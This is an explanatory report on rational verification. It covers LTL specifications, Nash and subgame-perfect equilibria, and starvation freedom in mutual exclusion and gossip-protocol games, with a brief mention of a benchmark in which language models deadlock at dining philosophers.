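# When rational agents keep a system correct: equilibrium behaviour, goal design and starvation freedom

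## Possible runs, equilibrium runs and what counts as correct

Rational verification is a branch of computer science that studies systems of interacting programs, each working for a different owner. It combines two older fields. Formal verification provides methods for proving that a system has a given property. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, provides a way to predict how the programs will behave when each pursues its own goal. Researchers ask what a system will do under that assumption, and whether its designer would accept the result.

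The literature calls such programs agents. Examples are trading programs that deal with one another on a market and the navigation software of cars that share a road. Each agent may do exactly what its owner asked while the system as a whole behaves badly. Suppose two offices share a printer, and the first office's software submits new jobs so quickly that the second office's jobs are never printed. The second office starves, even though nothing has crashed. Starvation freedom requires that every agent that keeps needing a resource or a service gets it again and again.

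### Correctness over every possible run

A server or a lift controller has no natural end point, so computer scientists describe its behaviour as a run, an infinite sequence of system states. A program usually has many possible runs because it can receive different inputs and may leave some choices open.

Under the classical definition of correctness, a designer writes a specification that picks out the acceptable runs, and the program is correct if every run it can produce is among them. In *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017) explain that the most successful way to test this is model checking. The engineer first represents the program as a finite graph. Each node is a state, labelled with the facts that hold there, and each edge is a step the program can take, so every infinite path from a starting node is a possible run. A software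 tool then determines whether the specification holds on every such path. If it does not, most tools return a path that breaks it, which gives the engineer a specific failure to fix.

The same procedure can check whether a property holds on at least one path, since a property holds on every path exactly when its negation holds on none. This explains why two founding papers define model checking differently. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) defines it as checking whether some run satisfies the formula, while the 2017 article defines it as checking whether every run does.

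Specifications need a precise language. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, or LTL, for the purpose in 1977. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds eventually, now or at some later state.
- G p: p holds always, from now on.
- p U q: p holds until q does, and q does hold at some point.

The requirement that a system never crashes is written G ¬crash. This is a safety property, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. GF served means that at every point in the run, service will still happen at some later point, so it happens infinitely often. This is a liveness property, and no finite observation can refute it, because a client that has waited for a million steps might be served on the next one.

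Starvation freedom is also a liveness property. For each agent i it reads:

GF need_i → GF served_i

If agent i needs the service infinitely often, agent i gets it infinitely often. When agents never stop needing the service, the condition is always true and the formula reduces to GF served_i. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses this shorter form in its examples and calls it non-starvation. A stricter version, G(request_i → F served_i), requires that every request be answered. If an agent asks once, gives up before being served and never asks again, the stricter version fails but the first one holds. The two versions agree if every request stays open until it is answered.

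Starvation freedom often fails the classical test. A shared system nearly always has a possible run in which some agents take the resource every time, and one such run is enough to make the system incorrect. Engineers commonly exclude these runs with a fairness assumption, which stipulates that the system never passes over a waiting component forever. Rational verification instead excludes runs that the agents would have no reason to produce. Defining those runs requires a model of agents with goals.

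### Games, strategies and equilibria

The standard model is the concurrent game. In the 2020 version by Gutierrez and colleagues, it consists of a finite set of agents, a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition function. In every state, all the agents simultaneously pick an action available to them there, and the combination of their actions determines the next state. The modeller labels each state with the facts true in it and gives each agent a goal, written as an LTL formula. An agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent.

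An agent's strategy is a finite-state machine. It has a finite number of internal states, a rule that selects an action in each state, and a rule that updates the state after every round according to what all the agents have just done. A strategy can therefore react to the behaviour of others and remember that a particular agent has deviated from the expected behaviour. In this setting, an agent can achieve with a finite machine whatever it can achieve with a complete record of the past.

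Once every agent has a strategy, the system produces exactly one run. Because the machines are finite, that run eventually repeats a loop forever. This makes a starving agent easy to recognise in principle, because the loop contains states in which it needs the service but none in which it gets it. The possible runs are all the runs that any combination of strategies can produce, whether or not the strategies are sensible.

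A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep right are in Nash equilibrium, since either would cause a crash by switching sides alone. They would also be in equilibrium if both kept left. The run that a Nash equilibrium produces is called an equilibrium run.

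A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter, because the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points the strategies themselves never lead to. For example, a shopkeeper who threatens to burn down his own shop if a rival opens next door may keep the rival away in a Nash equilibrium, but not in a subgame-perfect one, because once the rival had opened, he would be better off not carrying out the threat.

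A small game from Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, shows the same thing formally. There are three states, a, b and c, and play starts in a. A player drawn as a circle decides whether to stay in a or move on to b. Once in b, a player drawn as a square decides whether to stay there or move on to c, and c has no exit. Both players earn 1 if the run settles in b, and 0 if it settles in a or c. In LTL terms they share a single goal, FG b: from some point on, always b. (The players take turns, which is a special case of a concurrent game, one in which the waiting player has only one action available.)

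In one Nash equilibrium, the players reach their common goal. Circle moves to b, Square stays there, and neither can do better. In another, they fail to reach it. Circle's strategy is to stay in a forever, and Square's is to move to c as soon as play arrives in b. Circle cannot gain by moving to b, because Square would then move to c, where Circle also earns 0. Square cannot gain by changing its strategy, because it never has a choice to make on this run. The only runs that are never equilibrium runs are those that settle in c, since Square could have done better by staying in b.

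Subgame perfection removes the bad equilibrium. Once play is in b, Square would lose the payoff of 1 by moving to c, so it stays if its strategy is subgame-perfect. Circle can count on Square staying, so it moves.

The mechanism behind the bad equilibrium is general. Gutierrez and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that a run is a Nash equilibrium run exactly when, for every agent whose goal fails on it, the other agents can respond to any deviation by that agent in a way that still denies it its goal. The literature calls this response punishment. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not require that the punishing agents would want to carry it out.

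Nash equilibrium has a further weakness that informal accounts tend to hide. The formal definition requires only that an agent who deviates alone does not end up better off, whereas the 2017 article explains the equilibrium's appeal by noting that such an agent ends up worse off. The difference is small for an agent that achieves its goal, but it matters for one that is failing anyway, because that agent risks nothing by trying something else. Circle, stuck in a, would lose nothing by moving to b to see whether Square would actually follow its strategy.

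### Why look at equilibrium runs at all?

The case for doing so goes back to Wooldridge and colleagues, and the 2017 article repeats it with few changes. In an ordinary distributed system, all the components serve one designer, who can write one specification for the whole system. In a multi-agent system, different people or organisations delegate their goals to different agents, and there is no reason to expect those goals to agree. Each agent then has its own specification and counts as correct if it acts rationally to achieve it. On this view, no single standard of correctness remains for the system as a whole.

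They consider it legitimate to treat the agents as programs with open choices and model-check every possible run, as the classical method does. But they object that this gives equal weight to runs that no set of sensible agents would ever produce. Their example is eBay, where sellers must set a deadline for bids and bidders respond by waiting until the last possible moment, a practice known as sniping. The auction rules permit sniping along with countless other patterns of bidding, so predicting sniping in particular requires taking the bidders' preferences into account.

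Requiring a system to be correct in every possible run can also push its designer towards a useless system. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car whose first priority is the passenger's safety. If the car must be safe whatever other drivers do, its designer must allow for all the drivers in the world conspiring to kill the passenger, and the best strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage. A useful analysis should be able to assume that other drivers are trying to complete their own journeys.

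Equilibrium analysis also has a practical advantage, because it can work from what agents are trying to achieve. Brice and colleagues point out that it can be difficult or impossible to write an operational model of a human or a complex autonomous robot, which would set out step by step what it will do. It is often much easier to state the goals of the human or the robot.

These arguments justify examining different runs, but they do not quite justify the stronger claim that the system has no common standard. To check whether a property holds in equilibrium, one still needs a formula that describes that property of the whole system, and a designer, an operator or perhaps a regulator has to choose it. This is more explicit in Brice and colleagues' version, where one player, called Leader, stands for the system that the designer controls, and the problem is to check that Leader's objective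 holds against all rational responses by the other players. The designer's specification stays the same but has to hold on fewer runs. This reading of the argument is more defensible, and it is the one that makes it possible to ask whether a self-interested system has starvation freedom.

Checking a property only on equilibrium runs gives a weaker guarantee than checking it on every possible run, where it must hold whatever the agents want and however badly they reason. The weaker guarantee depends on the modeller having described the goals correctly and on the agents actually playing equilibrium strategies. It doesn't cover an agent that breaks down halfway, or whose owner wants to do damage, unless the model includes that possibility.

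A second objection concerns the choice of Nash equilibrium, which is only one of many notions of rational behaviour in game theory. Gutierrez and colleagues raise this point themselves in the 2020 paper. They mention subgame-perfect equilibrium and strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of agents can gain by changing strategy together, and concede that a run may count as correct under the Nash definition but fail these stricter ones. The run that stays in state a forever is an example. It is not subgame-perfect, and it is not a strong Nash equilibrium either, since Circle and Square could change their strategies jointly and both reach their goal. Gutierrez and colleagues consider Nash equilibrium "a natural and appropriate starting point", but do not argue that it is the only relevant notion.

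That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, though it leaves open which notion suits a given application. The choice matters less for a property that holds on all Nash equilibrium runs. Every subgame-perfect or strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the property holds on all runs of those stricter kinds too. A property that holds on only some Nash equilibrium runs may not carry over, because the runs that satisfy it may be the ones that rely on an empty threat.

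Later work by Brice and colleagues covers both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) also covers both, for systems that involve chance and run for a bounded number of steps.

### E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness

Researchers have turned the general question into three precise ones. Each takes a game as input, and the first two also take an LTL formula φ.

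- **E-Nash:** does φ hold on some Nash equilibrium run?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold on every Nash equilibrium run?
- **Non-emptiness:** does the game have a Nash equilibrium at all?

A method for solving E-Nash also solves A-Nash and non-emptiness. φ holds on every equilibrium run exactly when ¬φ holds on none, so one can settle A-Nash by running E-Nash on ¬φ. If an equilibrium run satisfies ¬φ, the procedure finds one, which serves as a counterexample, as in model checking. Non-emptiness is E-Nash with a formula that is always true. All three problems take far more computation than ordinary model checking when the goals are LTL formulas.

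The reduction also works in the other direction, using a construction that shows how a game can lack equilibria. Given any game and any formula φ, the construction adds two agents that each control one new bit, p and q. The first new agent's goal is that φ holds or the two bits are equal at the start, and the second's is that φ holds or the two bits differ at the start. On a run that satisfies φ, both achieve their goals. On any other run, exactly one of them fails, and it could have succeeded by choosing the opposite value for its bit, so no run that violates φ is an equilibrium run. The enlarged game therefore has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the original game has an equilibrium run that satisfies φ.

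Let φ be a formula that can never hold. Then one of the two new agents tries to match the other, which tries to mismatch, so no equilibrium exists in deterministic strategies.

If a game has no Nash equilibrium, it has no equilibrium runs, so every formula trivially holds on all of them. The answer to A-Nash is then yes for starvation freedom, but also yes for the formula that every agent starves. A positive answer to A-Nash is therefore informative only if the answer to non-emptiness is also positive.

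Brice and colleagues encountered the same problem with subgame-perfect equilibria and named it the temptation of chaos. In their example, each player's payoff is the long-run average of what it collects, and Leader controls nothing and always receives 0. The usual definition still accepts that Leader's empty strategy guarantees a payoff above 1, because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium and so no rational response that could disprove the guarantee. They propose testing a strategy against responses that are as rational as the game permits. Each of the other players may forgo a gain of up to ε, where ε is the smallest amount for which such responses exist (1 in this example). Leader still receives 0 against those responses, so this stricter definition rejects the guarantee. Among the classes of game they study, it changes the answer only for subgame-perfect equilibria with average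 payoffs, because rational responses always exist in the other cases.

### Sorting properties into three groups

Model checking and the equilibrium questions together divide the properties that a designer might want into three useful groups. Some hold on all possible runs. Others fail on some possible run but hold on all equilibrium runs. The remaining ones hold on some equilibrium runs and fail on others. (A property that holds on no equilibrium run at all is out of reach as long as the agents, their goals and the rules stay as they are.)

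The game with states a, b and c contains an example of each. The classification below is derived here from the definitions, and Brice and colleagues do not state it.

| Property | Formula | Possible runs | Nash equilibrium runs | Subgame-perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After leaving a, play never returns to it | G(¬a → G ¬a) | all | all | all |
| Play never reaches c | G ¬c | some | all | all |
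| Play reaches b | F b | some | some | all |

The first property follows from the layout of the game, since no step leads back to a. The second depends on what the players want, because Square can move to c but no equilibrium run ends there. The third holds if the players coordinate on the good equilibrium and fails if Circle stays put for fear of Square's threat. As the last column shows, the classification also depends on the notion of rationality. A designer who is confident that the players will ignore empty threats can move the third property up a group.

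If a property holds on all possible runs, the designer doesn't need to know anything about the agents' goals. If it holds on all equilibrium runs but not on all possible runs, the designer can leave the system alone, but should check the property again whenever an owner gives an agent a new goal, because the guarantee depends on the old goals.

The remaining properties are the most troublesome, because a good equilibrium and a bad one both exist. The agents could sustain the behaviour the designer wants without any outside force, but the bad equilibrium is just as stable by the Nash definition. The designer can try to steer the agents towards the good equilibrium, for instance by recommending strategies, or eliminate the bad one by changing the protocol's rules, the agents' goals or the payments they receive from outside.

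## Two processes that share one resource

Programs that share a printer, a file or a piece of memory usually have to take turns. The part of a program that uses the shared resource is called its critical section, and the code that decides which program enters next is called a mutual exclusion protocol. The problem is sixty years old and remains a standard test for starvation freedom. It is small enough that we can work out by hand what happens to a classical guarantee when the programs choose their own behaviour, and which changes to goals or rules restore it.

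### The classical problem

*Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (van Glabbeek, 2021) traces the problem to a 1965 paper by Edsger Dijkstra. Each process runs in a cycle that begins in a noncritical section, where it does its own work. When it needs the resource, it runs an entry protocol to negotiate with the other processes, enters its critical section, and then runs an exit protocol before returning to its noncritical section.

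Dijkstra required mutual exclusion and deadlock freedom. Donald Knuth added starvation freedom a year later. For two processes, let entry_i mean that process i is in its entry protocol and crit_i that it is in its critical section. The requirements are then:

- Mutual exclusion: G ¬(crit_1 ∧ crit_2). The processes are never in their critical sections together.
- Deadlock freedom: G((entry_1 ∨ entry_2) → F(crit_1 ∨ crit_2)). If some process is trying to enter, some process eventually does.
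- Starvation freedom: G(entry_i → F crit_i), for each i. Every process that tries to enter eventually does.

Starvation freedom implies deadlock freedom, but the reverse is not true. A protocol that repeatedly admits process 1 while process 2 waits forever is deadlock-free but starves process 2. A process cannot withdraw from its entry protocol, so every request stays open until it is answered, and the two versions of starvation freedom in the previous section are equivalent here.

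Dijkstra also required that a protocol not rely on the relative speeds of the processes, and that a process stopping in its noncritical section not block the others. He assumed that every process leaves its critical section after a finite time, since no protocol could work otherwise.

### What a proof of starvation freedom assumes

A model of two processes has possible runs that no real machine would produce. On one of them, process 1 waits in a loop, reading the same variable over and over, while process 2 never takes its next step even though nothing stands in its way. Process 2 starves, so a model checker reports a violation. Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck (2025), in *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms*, call this a spurious counterexample. To exclude such runs, an engineer adopts a completeness criterion, a rule that determines which runs of the model represent real executions.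 These are the usual candidates, from the weakest assumption to the strongest:

- Progress: the system does not stop while some step is possible.
- Justness: if a step is possible, then eventually either that step occurs or another one occurs that interferes with it, for instance by occupying a variable that it needs.
- Weak fairness: a task that stays possible without interruption eventually occurs. In LTL this is G(G possible → F occurs).
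- Strong fairness: a task that is possible infinitely often eventually occurs, or G(GF possible → F occurs).

Van Glabbeek illustrates the difference between weak fairness and justness with a bartender who serves Alice and Cameron forever and never serves Bart. Weak fairness excludes this run, but justness allows it because serving Alice takes up the attention that Bart's order needs. If Bart's order did not compete with the others, justness alone would guarantee his beer.

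The choice matters because a fairness assumption can provide what the protocol itself is supposed to achieve. Assuming fairness means assuming that whatever a process tries often enough will eventually succeed. Van Glabbeek finds that under weak fairness even a protocol he calls the gatekeeper meets every requirement, although he expects most researchers in the area to reject it as a solution.

Van Glabbeek and colleagues therefore assume only justness, with an exception that lets a process stay in its noncritical section forever. Dekker's algorithm shows why the exception is needed. If a read may overlap with a write and return either the old or the new value, process 1 can be left waiting for process 0 to change a shared variable after process 0 has returned to its noncritical section for good. A model that required every process to leave that section again would miss this failure.

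The study covered over a dozen algorithms under six models of memory, with two or three processes, so any failure that needs four would have gone undetected. The results for Peterson's algorithm, a well-known simplification of Dekker's, are typical. A process raises a flag, writes its own number into a shared variable called turn, and waits until the other's flag is down or turn holds the other's number. The process that wrote to turn last gives way. The algorithm is free of starvation if reads and writes behave as though they happened one at a time and if reading a variable cannot hold up a write to it. If reads can hold up writes, Peterson's algorithm guarantees only mutual exclusion, and no algorithm in the study achieved starvation freedom or even deadlock freedom.

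No protocol can guarantee starvation freedom in such a memory. Process 2 has to announce its interest by writing to a variable that process 1 reads. If process 1 keeps reading that variable quickly enough, the write never starts, and process 1 enters its critical section repeatedly without detecting that process 2 is waiting. This argument uses Dijkstra's condition that the protocol may not rely on relative speeds. The study leaves open whether deadlock freedom is also impossible in such a memory.

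Better protocol rules can sometimes prevent starvation when the hardware does not. A construction by Yoah Bar-David turns any protocol with mutual exclusion and deadlock freedom into one that is also free of starvation. Van Glabbeek and colleagues applied it to two algorithms, and it removed starvation in every memory model where the original algorithm was free of deadlock.

### When the processes choose for themselves

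In all this work, a process chooses only whether to leave its noncritical section, and then executes the protocol as written. An owner who cares only about his own program's access might prefer different code. A game can model this by letting every process choose its behaviour at every step. The game below and its variants were worked out by hand for this report and do not come from the literature.

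In each round, each of the two processes either requests the resource or waits. A lone requester uses the resource for that round. If both request it, they clash and neither uses it. Both processes always need the resource, so whether to request it in a given round is a tactical choice. The goal of process i is GF use_i.

The rules guarantee mutual exclusion on every run. Starvation freedom is the formula GF use_1 ∧ GF use_2. A run ends in deadlock if, from some point on, neither process uses the resource.

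Either process can block the other forever by requesting in every round. Every possible run is therefore an equilibrium run, because each process can play its part in the run and, if the other ever departs from it, request in every round from then on.

Suppose process 1 fails its goal on this run and deviates. It may gain one use in that round. From the next round on, process 2 always requests, so process 1 is never again the only requester. One extra use does not help it achieve a goal that requires infinitely many. The same holds for process 2, and a process that already achieves its goal has nothing to gain by deviating. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

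Assuming that the processes are rational excludes no runs here. In equilibrium, the processes can take turns, but they can also clash forever, or process 1 can use the resource in every round while process 2 waits. Starvation freedom therefore holds in some equilibria but not all, so the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

Requiring subgame perfection does not rule out any of these outcomes either. The strategies can be changed so that both processes request forever after any deviation. Once both are doing so, neither can gain by stopping alone, so the strategies are in equilibrium from every point that play could reach.

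### Giving both processes the same goal

The problem seems to come from a conflict of interest, which a designer might remove by giving each process the full specification, GF use_1 ∧ GF use_2, as its goal. Each process then achieves its goal only if both use the resource infinitely often.

Clashing for ever is still an equilibrium. If process 1 starts to wait, process 2 gets the resource but process 1 doesn't, so the shared goal fails. If process 1 keeps requesting, the clash continues. The same holds for process 2. The run on which process 1 always requests and process 2 always waits is also still an equilibrium, since process 1 cannot make process 2 request and process 2 cannot make process 1 stop. All the equilibria constructed above remain equilibria, because a process that faces permanent requests never uses the resource, and that is enough to make the shared goal fail.

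Circle and Square also shared a goal, but subgame perfection removed their bad equilibrium because Square could secure the common payoff alone once play had reached b. Here, neither process can repair the outcome alone at any point in play if the other requests for ever, although the two could do so together.

Language models have run into a similar difficulty in Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of a single language model play all the philosophers, with a prompt that stated the goal but no means of coordination. When the copies acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of episodes for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%.

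When Gemini was also told that even-numbered philosophers should reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, none of 20 episodes ended in deadlock. With so few episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Three rounds of discussion before each action had the same effect, but a single round left the deadlock rate at 87%.

The parallel has limits. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a deadlock as soon as all the forks were taken and nobody could eat. A philosopher could still have put a fork down, so these deadlocks need not be equilibria. The agents also followed advice they were free to ignore, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, the experiment supports the modest point that agents can know the goal without knowing who should give way.

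### Changing the rule for ties

We can instead change the protocol and restore the original goals, so that process i's only goal is again GF use_i. If both processes request the resource, the one that used it less recently gets it. The system needs one bit of memory to record which process used the resource last. This bit can initially be set to process 2, so that process 1 wins the first tie.

Each process can now force its goal by requesting in every round. Suppose process 1 does so. If it fails to get the resource in some round, then process 2 must have used it, and process 2 is recorded as its user. Process 1 then gets the resource in the next round, whether process 2 requests or waits. Process 1 therefore uses the resource at least once in every two rounds. The same argument applies to process 2.

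The equilibrium runs are exactly the possible runs that are starvation-free. No equilibrium run can starve either process, because a starving process could achieve its goal by switching to always requesting the resource. Conversely, every possible starvation-free run is an equilibrium run, since both processes achieve their goals and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. At least one such run exists, because two processes that always request the resource alternate in using it.

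The new rule alone guarantees, on every possible run, that a process which requests infinitely often uses the resource infinitely often. When process 1 loses a tie, the record is set to process 2 and stays that way until process 1 has had its turn, so process 1's next request succeeds. This is a classical guarantee, which holds whatever the processes want. The goals ensure that both processes keep requesting in equilibrium. Runs on which both wait for ever are still possible, but no equilibrium produces them.

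Using the new rule together with the shared goal makes matters worse. Suppose both processes always wait. If process 1 starts to request, it gets the resource, but process 2 never does, so the shared goal still fails. Waiting for ever is therefore an equilibrium. Every other possible run is also an equilibrium, supported by strategies under which both processes wait for ever after any departure from that run. These equilibria are also subgame-perfect.

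| Rule when both request | Goal of process i | Nash equilibrium runs | Starvation freedom on all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets the resource | GF use_i | all possible runs | no |
| Neither gets the resource | GF use_1 ∧ GF use_2 | all possible runs | no |
| The less recent user gets it | GF use_i | exactly the starvation-free runs | yes |
| The less recent user gets it | GF use_1 ∧ GF use_2 | all possible runs | no |

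A process with the shared goal needs the other process to ask for the resource and can't force it to, whereas a process whose goal covers only itself doesn't depend on the other once the rule protects it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari observed a failure much like the equilibrium of permanent waiting. When the philosophers acted one after another, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of episodes because they waited so often that time ran out. GPT-5.2, Gemini and even the random agents never deadlocked.

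### The forcing lemma

The argument for the new rule does not depend on the details of the game. It is an instance of a general lemma:

If an agent can force its goal, it achieves that goal in every Nash equilibrium.

For the proof, suppose that agent i has a strategy that achieves its goal whatever the others do, but that its goal fails on the run of some Nash equilibrium. If agent i switches to that strategy while the others keep theirs, its goal holds, so it gains by changing its strategy alone. This contradicts the definition of Nash equilibrium.

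Suppose every agent can force its goal and the goals together imply the specification φ. Then all the goals hold on every equilibrium run, so φ does too, and the answer to A-Nash is yes. The answer is not vacuous, because an equilibrium exists. If every agent plays its forcing strategy, all the goals hold and no agent can gain by deviating.

A designer can therefore avoid most of the work of equilibrium analysis by checking first whether each agent can achieve its goal against the worst behaviour of all the others, and then whether the goals imply the specification φ. The shared goal fails the first check under both tie rules, even though it trivially implies φ.

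The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one agent chooses between left and right, a second agent has no choice, and both want left. The second agent cannot force its goal but achieves it in every equilibrium, because the first agent will choose left to achieve its own goal.

### Winners, losers and punishment

If some agents cannot force their goals, we need a description of all the equilibrium runs, including those on which some agent fails. The punishment result of Gutierrez and colleagues from the previous section gives us one, once we know the states from which punishment works. We only need to check the losers on a run, the agents whose goals fail, because the winners have no reason to deviate.

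Each loser j has a punishment region, which is the set of states from which all the other agents, acting as a team, have a strategy that makes j's goal fail however j plays. A run is an equilibrium run exactly when, for every loser j and at every step, any different action by j alone would lead to a state in j's punishment region.

For some goals, a state of the original system does not contain enough information for this test. If j's goal is F p, for example, the result depends on whether p has already happened. The states must then also record each goal's progress, and the algorithm in the next section adds this record. Goals of the form GF use_i don't need it, because no finite sequence of rounds determines whether they are met.

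For the first half of the proof, suppose that a run fails the test, so that loser j can reach a state outside its punishment region by changing a single action. Whatever strategies the others have adopted, j has some way to achieve its goal from that state. Agent j can therefore follow the run up to that step, deviate and succeed, so the run does not come from an equilibrium.

If a run passes the test, the agents can use strategies that track the current state, the position on the run and which loser, if any, has deviated. As long as nobody has deviated, each agent plays its part in the run. If loser j deviates, the others punish j from then on. No loser can gain by deviating, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

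Under the original rule of the request-or-wait game, with either kind of goal, each process's punishment region contains every state, so every run passes the test, no matter which processes lose. Under the new rule with the individual goals, the punishment regions are empty, so the only runs that pass are those on which both processes win.

The description also sharpens the forcing lemma. The team has to settle on a strategy before j chooses its reply, so an agent that cannot force its goal may still be impossible to punish. In the previous section's example, two agents each set one bit, and one wants the bits to match while the other wants them to differ. Neither can force its goal, but neither can be punished either, because each has a winning reply to any fixed choice by the other.

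If the other agents cannot punish an agent from the start, that agent achieves its goal in every equilibrium, by the same proof as before. But this condition does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and the game with the two bits has none. A designer who relies on this weaker condition must therefore check separately that an equilibrium exists, which is unnecessary when the forcing lemma applies.

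### Protection that does not need a new rule

Sometimes the designer can't install an arbiter that settles ties, and the processes have to protect themselves with their own code. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, study this problem for two processes with shared memory. Their method constructs missing parts of the processes automatically. Each process has its own specification, consisting of mutual exclusion and starvation freedom for itself:

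G(¬crit_1 ∨ ¬crit_2) ∧ G(flag_i → F crit_i)

Neither process can ensure that this formula holds against arbitrary behaviour, because the other might enter its critical section while the first is still inside. Designing the two processes together avoids this problem but relies on them to cooperate. In an experiment, the tool produced a pair that met the specification, but process 2 could enter its critical section only after process 1 had written to `turn`. Process 2 therefore starved if process 1 stayed in its noncritical section, which Dijkstra's conditions allow.

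Bloem and colleagues use a compromise called assume-guarantee synthesis. With any partner, process 1 must guarantee Φ_2 → Φ_1, meaning that it meets its own specification Φ_1 whenever the partner meets Φ_2. Process 2 must likewise guarantee Φ_1 → Φ_2, and the two together must satisfy both specifications. When Bloem and colleagues let each process decide whether to wait using only the variable turn and the other process's flag, the only solution was Peterson's algorithm.

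The same idea works in the request-or-wait game under the original rule, where clashes are still possible and each process's goal is again just GF use_i. Process 1 requests until it has used the resource, then waits until process 2 has used it, and repeats. Process 2 does the same but begins by waiting, so the two alternate. While process 1 is requesting, process 2 cannot use the resource, so process 2 cannot starve process 1 without starving itself. The same holds with the roles reversed.

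Recommending these strategies gives the owners a good equilibrium that tolerates some changes, although the bad equilibria remain. If an owner replaces his program and the new one still gets the resource infinitely often, the other process does too. The strategies rely on both processes needing the resource forever. If process 2 stopped needing it, process 1 would wait indefinitely for process 2 to take its turn. Peterson's algorithm avoids this with its flags, because a process whose flag is down does not block the other.

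Game theory calls this kind of protection a *secure equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent can make another's goal fail without also failing its own. *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (2024) notes that researchers have used secure equilibria to construct mutual exclusion protocols. The paper itself gives each component a new specification that it can meet without help from the others, in place of a strategy that punishes deviations. The new specifications state the minimum cooperation that each component must give the others. In the terms of the forcing lemma, the method looks for a goal that each component can force, such that these goals together secure the original ones.

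## Replicated servers that exchange gossip

Many online services keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that clients can still reach it when one server is busy or down. The copies come to differ as clients make changes, so the servers must update one another. In a gossip protocol, they do this by exchanging messages at intervals. If a server stops serving clients while it gossips, a system that balances the two tasks badly can starve its clients or let its data go stale.

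In a 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues modelled replicated servers that exchange gossip as a game. They used the model mainly to test the speed of EVE (the Equilibrium Verification Environment), their tool for answering equilibrium questions, and they claim no wider importance for the model. It is still instructive because the servers achieve starvation freedom without an arbiter, and a small change to their goals removes that property.

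### The model

Each copy of the data sits with a replica manager, a server that is either in service mode or in gossip mode. Let s_i mean that manager i is in service mode. All managers start in service, and the game then proceeds in rounds:

- A manager in service mode chooses whether to stay there or switch to gossip mode.
- A manager in gossip mode returns to service in the next round if at least one other manager is in gossip mode too. One round is enough because gossip messages are short.

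The goal of manager i is GF ¬s_i, to be in gossip mode infinitely often.

These rules don't specify what happens to a manager that gossips alone. In SRML, the modelling language that EVE reads, each agent has a list of commands with conditions attached, and its variables keep their values whenever none of those conditions holds. A lone gossiper has no command it can execute, so it stays in gossip mode until a partner joins it and cannot go back to its clients until then.

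With two managers there are four states. In the table, S stands for service and G for gossip, and the first letter refers to manager 1.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| SS | both serve | SS, SG, GS, GG |
| SG | manager 2 waits for a partner | SG, GG |
| GS | manager 1 waits for a partner | GS, GG |
| GG | the two exchange gossip | SS |

That makes nine transitions. In general, n managers have 2^n states and 3^n transitions, since a manager in service has two options in each round and a manager in gossip mode has no choice.

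### Why nobody starves in equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues claim that every equilibrium run has two non-starvation properties: the managers gossip infinitely often, and clients can be served infinitely often. They support the claim with automated checks. The proof below was worked out by hand for this report and covers two or more managers.

Each manager can force its goal, GF ¬s_i, by switching to gossip mode whenever it is in service. If a partner turns up, the manager returns to service and switches again in the next round. If no partner ever turns up, it stays in gossip mode forever, which also satisfies the goal. The forcing lemma therefore implies that every manager is in gossip mode infinitely often on every equilibrium run.

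Suppose that on some equilibrium run manager i stops serving for good, so it stays in gossip mode from some round onwards. Any other manager j is in gossip mode infinitely often, so at some later round i and j are both in gossip mode. The rules then return i to service, which contradicts the assumption. Every manager therefore also serves infinitely often.

Each manager also takes part in infinitely many gossip exchanges, because it leaves gossip mode infinitely often and can leave only after meeting a partner there. If all managers play their forcing strategies, they are in equilibrium, and the system alternates between everyone serving and everyone gossiping. More generally, the equilibrium runs are exactly the possible runs on which every manager is in gossip mode infinitely often, since no manager on such a run has anything to gain.

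This argument depends on the rule that a lone gossiper waits. If a lone gossiper could return to service by itself, two managers could take turns in gossip mode, moving from SG to GS and back, without ever being in it at the same time. Both would achieve their goals, so the run would be an equilibrium, but they would never exchange updates.

### What the transitions already guarantee

At least one manager serves infinitely often on every possible run, whether or not the managers act rationally. This is because whenever all managers are in gossip mode, the rules return them all to service in the next round.

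Gutierrez and colleagues checked these two properties with EVE. They used an E-Nash query to check whether some equilibrium sustains "all RMs forever gossiping" (RM is short for replica manager), and the answer was no. They used an A-Nash query to check whether at least one manager serves infinitely often in all equilibria, and the answer was yes. Both answers are correct, but ordinary model checking would have given the same ones, so the experiments don't test whether the goals affect the result.

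In some possible runs, all managers serve forever and the copies never converge. In others, the system remains in state GS, where manager 1 waits for a partner and its own clients starve. Neither kind of run is an equilibrium run.

| Property | Possible runs | Equilibrium runs |
|---|---|---|
| Some manager serves infinitely often | all | all |
| Every manager serves infinitely often | some | all |
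| Every manager gossips infinitely often | some | all |

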